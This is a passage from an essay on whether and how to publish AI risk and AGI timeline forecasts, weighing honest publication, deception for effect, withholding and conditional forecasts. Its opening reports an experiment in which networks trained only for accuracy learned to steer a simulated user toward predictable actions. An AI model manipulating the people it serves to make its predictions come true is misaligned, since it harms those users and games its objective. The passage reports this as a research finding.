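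Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, when no forecaster can score better by changing only its own forecast, the government picks the best option and every forecaster reports honestly on that option. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and forecasters of AI risk are far from knowing them. Hudson also trained small neural networks to predict the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user. Networks trained only for accuracy learned to steer the user towards predictable actions, and the user soon stopped benefiting from further training. Under zero-sum scoring the user kept benefiting, even when the competing predictions differed somewhat.

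A government that hears only one forecaster has fewer options:

- It can pay mainly for good outcomes and add a small bonus for accuracy. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference between the best option and the next best. But the government must then specify how good each outcome is.
- It can sometimes choose at random, so that a lie about any option might come to light. Few governments would promise to try a policy they expected to end in disaster.
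- It can subtract the unavoidable unpredictability of the event from the score. In the case of the hurrying developers, the honest 25% would then have an error of zero and the false 0% an error of 0.0025. Estimating that unpredictability takes at least two comparable outcomes after each response, and extinction happens at most once.

Few people who publish AI risk estimates receive a formal score. They gain or lose reputation, funding and attention instead, and their honesty depends largely on the policy they choose for themselves.

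### A researcher with a two-year forecast

Suppose a respected researcher believes that AGI is two years away and dangerous, and expects that publishing her estimate will speed up investment. If she says nothing, AGI arrives in month 24, and governments start preparing in month 15, when the signs have become obvious, which gives them nine months. If she publishes, the extra investment brings AGI forward to month 20. Governments that believe her start preparing in month 3 and have 17 months, while those that ignore her still start in month 15 and have only five.

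On these figures, publishing gives governments more time on average if there is more than a one-in-three chance that they believe her. More generally, publishing gains time if it brings preparation forward by more than it brings AGI forward. She may also be overestimating the effect on investment. Most venture capital funds are too small to buy much of a leading developer, and the investors who are large enough can ask the developers directly.

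A forecaster could publish her honest figure whatever its effect, publish whatever figure would have the best effect, withhold the forecast, or avoid probabilities altogether.

### Publishing the honest figure

Under this policy the researcher says "two years". Readers can rely on her because they know she did not choose the number to influence them. She also does not have to predict how investors and governments will react, which may be harder than predicting AI.

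In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways true information can do harm and suggests that one of them, damage to norms, may be the strongest reason for uncompromising truthfulness. Norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting are fragile, and each convenient exception weakens them. A researcher who slants one forecast for a good cause makes it easier for others to do the same.

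The objection is that the forecaster foresees the harm and publishes anyway. King and Mertens describe how nobody may have to justify the result in such cases, because the forecaster says she only made a prediction and the people who acted on it say they only relied on one. Honesty rules out false forecasts, but it does not require a forecaster to publish everything she believes, or to present it in the way most useful to investors.

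### Publishing for effect

A researcher might give a false estimate of "ten years" to calm investors. If a false date would prevent a catastrophe, insisting on the true one seems to put her own honesty before other people's lives. This is the best argument for giving a false date, but it depends on her knowing what effect that date would have.

A forecaster probably doesn't know whether publishing a reassuring date for AGI will help. Investors and governments read the same forecast, so a date that calms one group also calms the other. Suppose that investors ignore her and AGI still arrives in month 24, but governments relax and start preparing in month 18. That leaves governments six months to prepare, less than if she had published nothing. Safety researchers who trusted her would also begin projects that take too long to finish before AGI arrives.

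Deception is also hard to keep up, because audiences that suspect it discount honest figures too. If researchers with different aims all followed this policy, some would say two years to push governments to act and others ten to calm investors, and readers would learn more from the published dates about the researchers' politics than about AI. Deception seems the worst of the four policies for anyone who expects to publish more than once.

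### Withholding the forecast

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of the types he describes fit AI forecasts well. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, and a capable developer may need nothing more than the idea. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something important that is already public.

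If the researcher's forecast depends on a new training method, describing the method creates a data hazard. Publishing only the date mainly creates an attention hazard. She can therefore publish the date and withhold the method, but this makes her reasoning harder to check.

A date could also make it harder for rivals to cooperate. Bostrom points out that players in a repeated game may cooperate because each wants the other's cooperation in later rounds. If they learn which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and cooperation can unravel back to the first round. Companies that expect the first AGI to settle their competition for good might treat an estimate of "two years" as the date of the last round. A vague date would leave them more reason to keep their agreements.

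Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers. He also warns that clumsy suppression backfires. Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former intelligence officer, made it a bestseller. When the danger comes from partial information, the solution is to publish more.

Withholding an estimate is of limited use mainly because other people still publish theirs. Suppose five equally competent researchers expect AGI in 2, 4, 10, 20 and 30 years, a median of 10. If the two with the shortest timelines stay silent for fear of encouraging investors, the median of the published forecasts is 20. Officials then plan for a later date than the experts as a group expect, while AI companies go on promising early AGI to their investors.

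Publishing an estimate also lets critics point out mistakes in the researcher's reasoning. If she tells only colleagues she trusts, an error can spread among them unchecked, and other groups have to work out the same arguments again. She could brief a government in private, but Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them. If only the officials she briefed knew the forecast, they could use it to justify decisions that nobody else could question.

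Withholding information makes the most sense for little-known technical details that would directly help someone build AI, and much less sense for a forecast date when many others are publishing their own.

### Publishing no probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. They reject three ways to justify such an estimate. Past cases can't support it, because nothing similar has happened. No theory supports it the way physics supports estimates of asteroid risk. Personal judgement can't support it either, because people's judgements differ enormously.

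In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median among forecasters with strong records on other subjects was 0.38%.

A good forecasting record doesn't show whose risk estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under squared error. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on elections and still report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%.

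Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people they affect, and that "an expert guessed 10%" is a poor justification. Readers interpret the numbers inconsistently too. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she put her estimate at 15% and called herself an optimist.

This is a strong argument against treating the figures as measurements, but a weaker one about what governments should do. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it either. If no number is published, readers will still guess their own, and nobody can challenge those guesses.

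The policy of publishing no probabilities goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who say they are not asking forecasters to stop. They want each forecast to come with an explanation of its method and evidence, and they prefer forecasts of milestones, which people can check. The researcher's two-year forecast names a milestone, but "AGI" is too vague to check. Their example is a forecasting site where the crowd put a 96% chance on machines matching human intelligence by 2040. The question defined this by performance in graduate exams, so they agreed with the forecast but thought it was of little use for policy.

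She should therefore name a task that matters outside an exam, such as running a company's software projects without supervision. This would make her forecast clearer, but it wouldn't solve her original problem, because investors may find a precise commercial milestone even more attractive than a vague promise of AGI.

### Better forms of publication

The researcher should probably publish an honest date and leave out technical details that would help builders. She can reduce the remaining harm by carefully choosing the form in which she publishes the date.

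A forecaster can improve her estimate by stating its conditions. She could forecast AGI in two years if spending on computing keeps growing at its present rate, and in four if it stays flat. Neither figure would become wrong if her forecast sped up investment. Officials would also learn how much time a limit on computing might gain them. Climate scientists already forecast temperatures this way, under several emissions scenarios. The proof by Boeken and colleagues supports this approach only if the condition covers every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. If the forecast also draws talented people into AI, for example, AGI could arrive sooner at the same level of spending.

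The conditions in a conditional forecast have to be specific. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that "no mitigation" has no clear meaning for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell a better product. "No outside testing before release" is a much clearer condition than "business as usual". No trial seems to have tested whether officials make better decisions with conditional forecasts than with unconditional ones.

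The researcher can also name decision points, which Saffron Huang found missing from *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues suggest revisiting plans when, for example, AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. They would also base each decision on its own evidence, using tests of dangerous abilities to guide safety rules and observed job losses to guide help for workers. For the two-year forecast, the researcher would say what should be visible in six months and what a government should do if it appears. Readers could then learn early if the forecast was going wrong. The American restrictions of 2026 are some evidence for publishing forecasts in this form, since they followed an observed ability and not a forecast.

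Estimates of AI risk should be published separately from estimates of rival developers' progress. Readers can learn that AGI may be dangerous without learning that a competitor is six months behind, which is the kind of news that makes developers in a race hurry. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reports the same pattern in economic models of competing firms. It also lists reasons for firms to reveal their own progress, such as showing commitment or persuading cautious competitors to give up. A forecaster who repeats a company's account of its lead may therefore be helping the company influence its rivals.

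Governments negotiating a limit still need to know how close the rivals are, so the figures should be separated but not hidden. If a forecaster publishes the gap only when it is large, readers will take silence to mean that it is small. It would be safer to publish on a fixed schedule or not at all. Even if the two figures are published separately, a newspaper can put them in one headline. The evidence here is almost entirely theoretical.

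Bostrom notes that a vivid description can provoke reactions that a dry account of the same event would not. A scenario may therefore move readers who would ignore a table, but its author has less control over whether it makes them cautious or eager to win.

Finally, the researcher's forecast should not be the only one that officials hear. Sarma and colleagues want several forecasting bodies in universities, governments and civil society, all independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. King and Mertens want forecasters to work more closely with the people who use their predictions, because otherwise both groups may fail to notice that a prediction is changing its own outcome. The two recommendations are compatible if forecasters are independent of AI companies but work closely with officials. Hudson's result gives some theoretical support for having several forecasters, but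 only if officials compare their accuracy instead of rewarding whichever one alarms or reassures them most.
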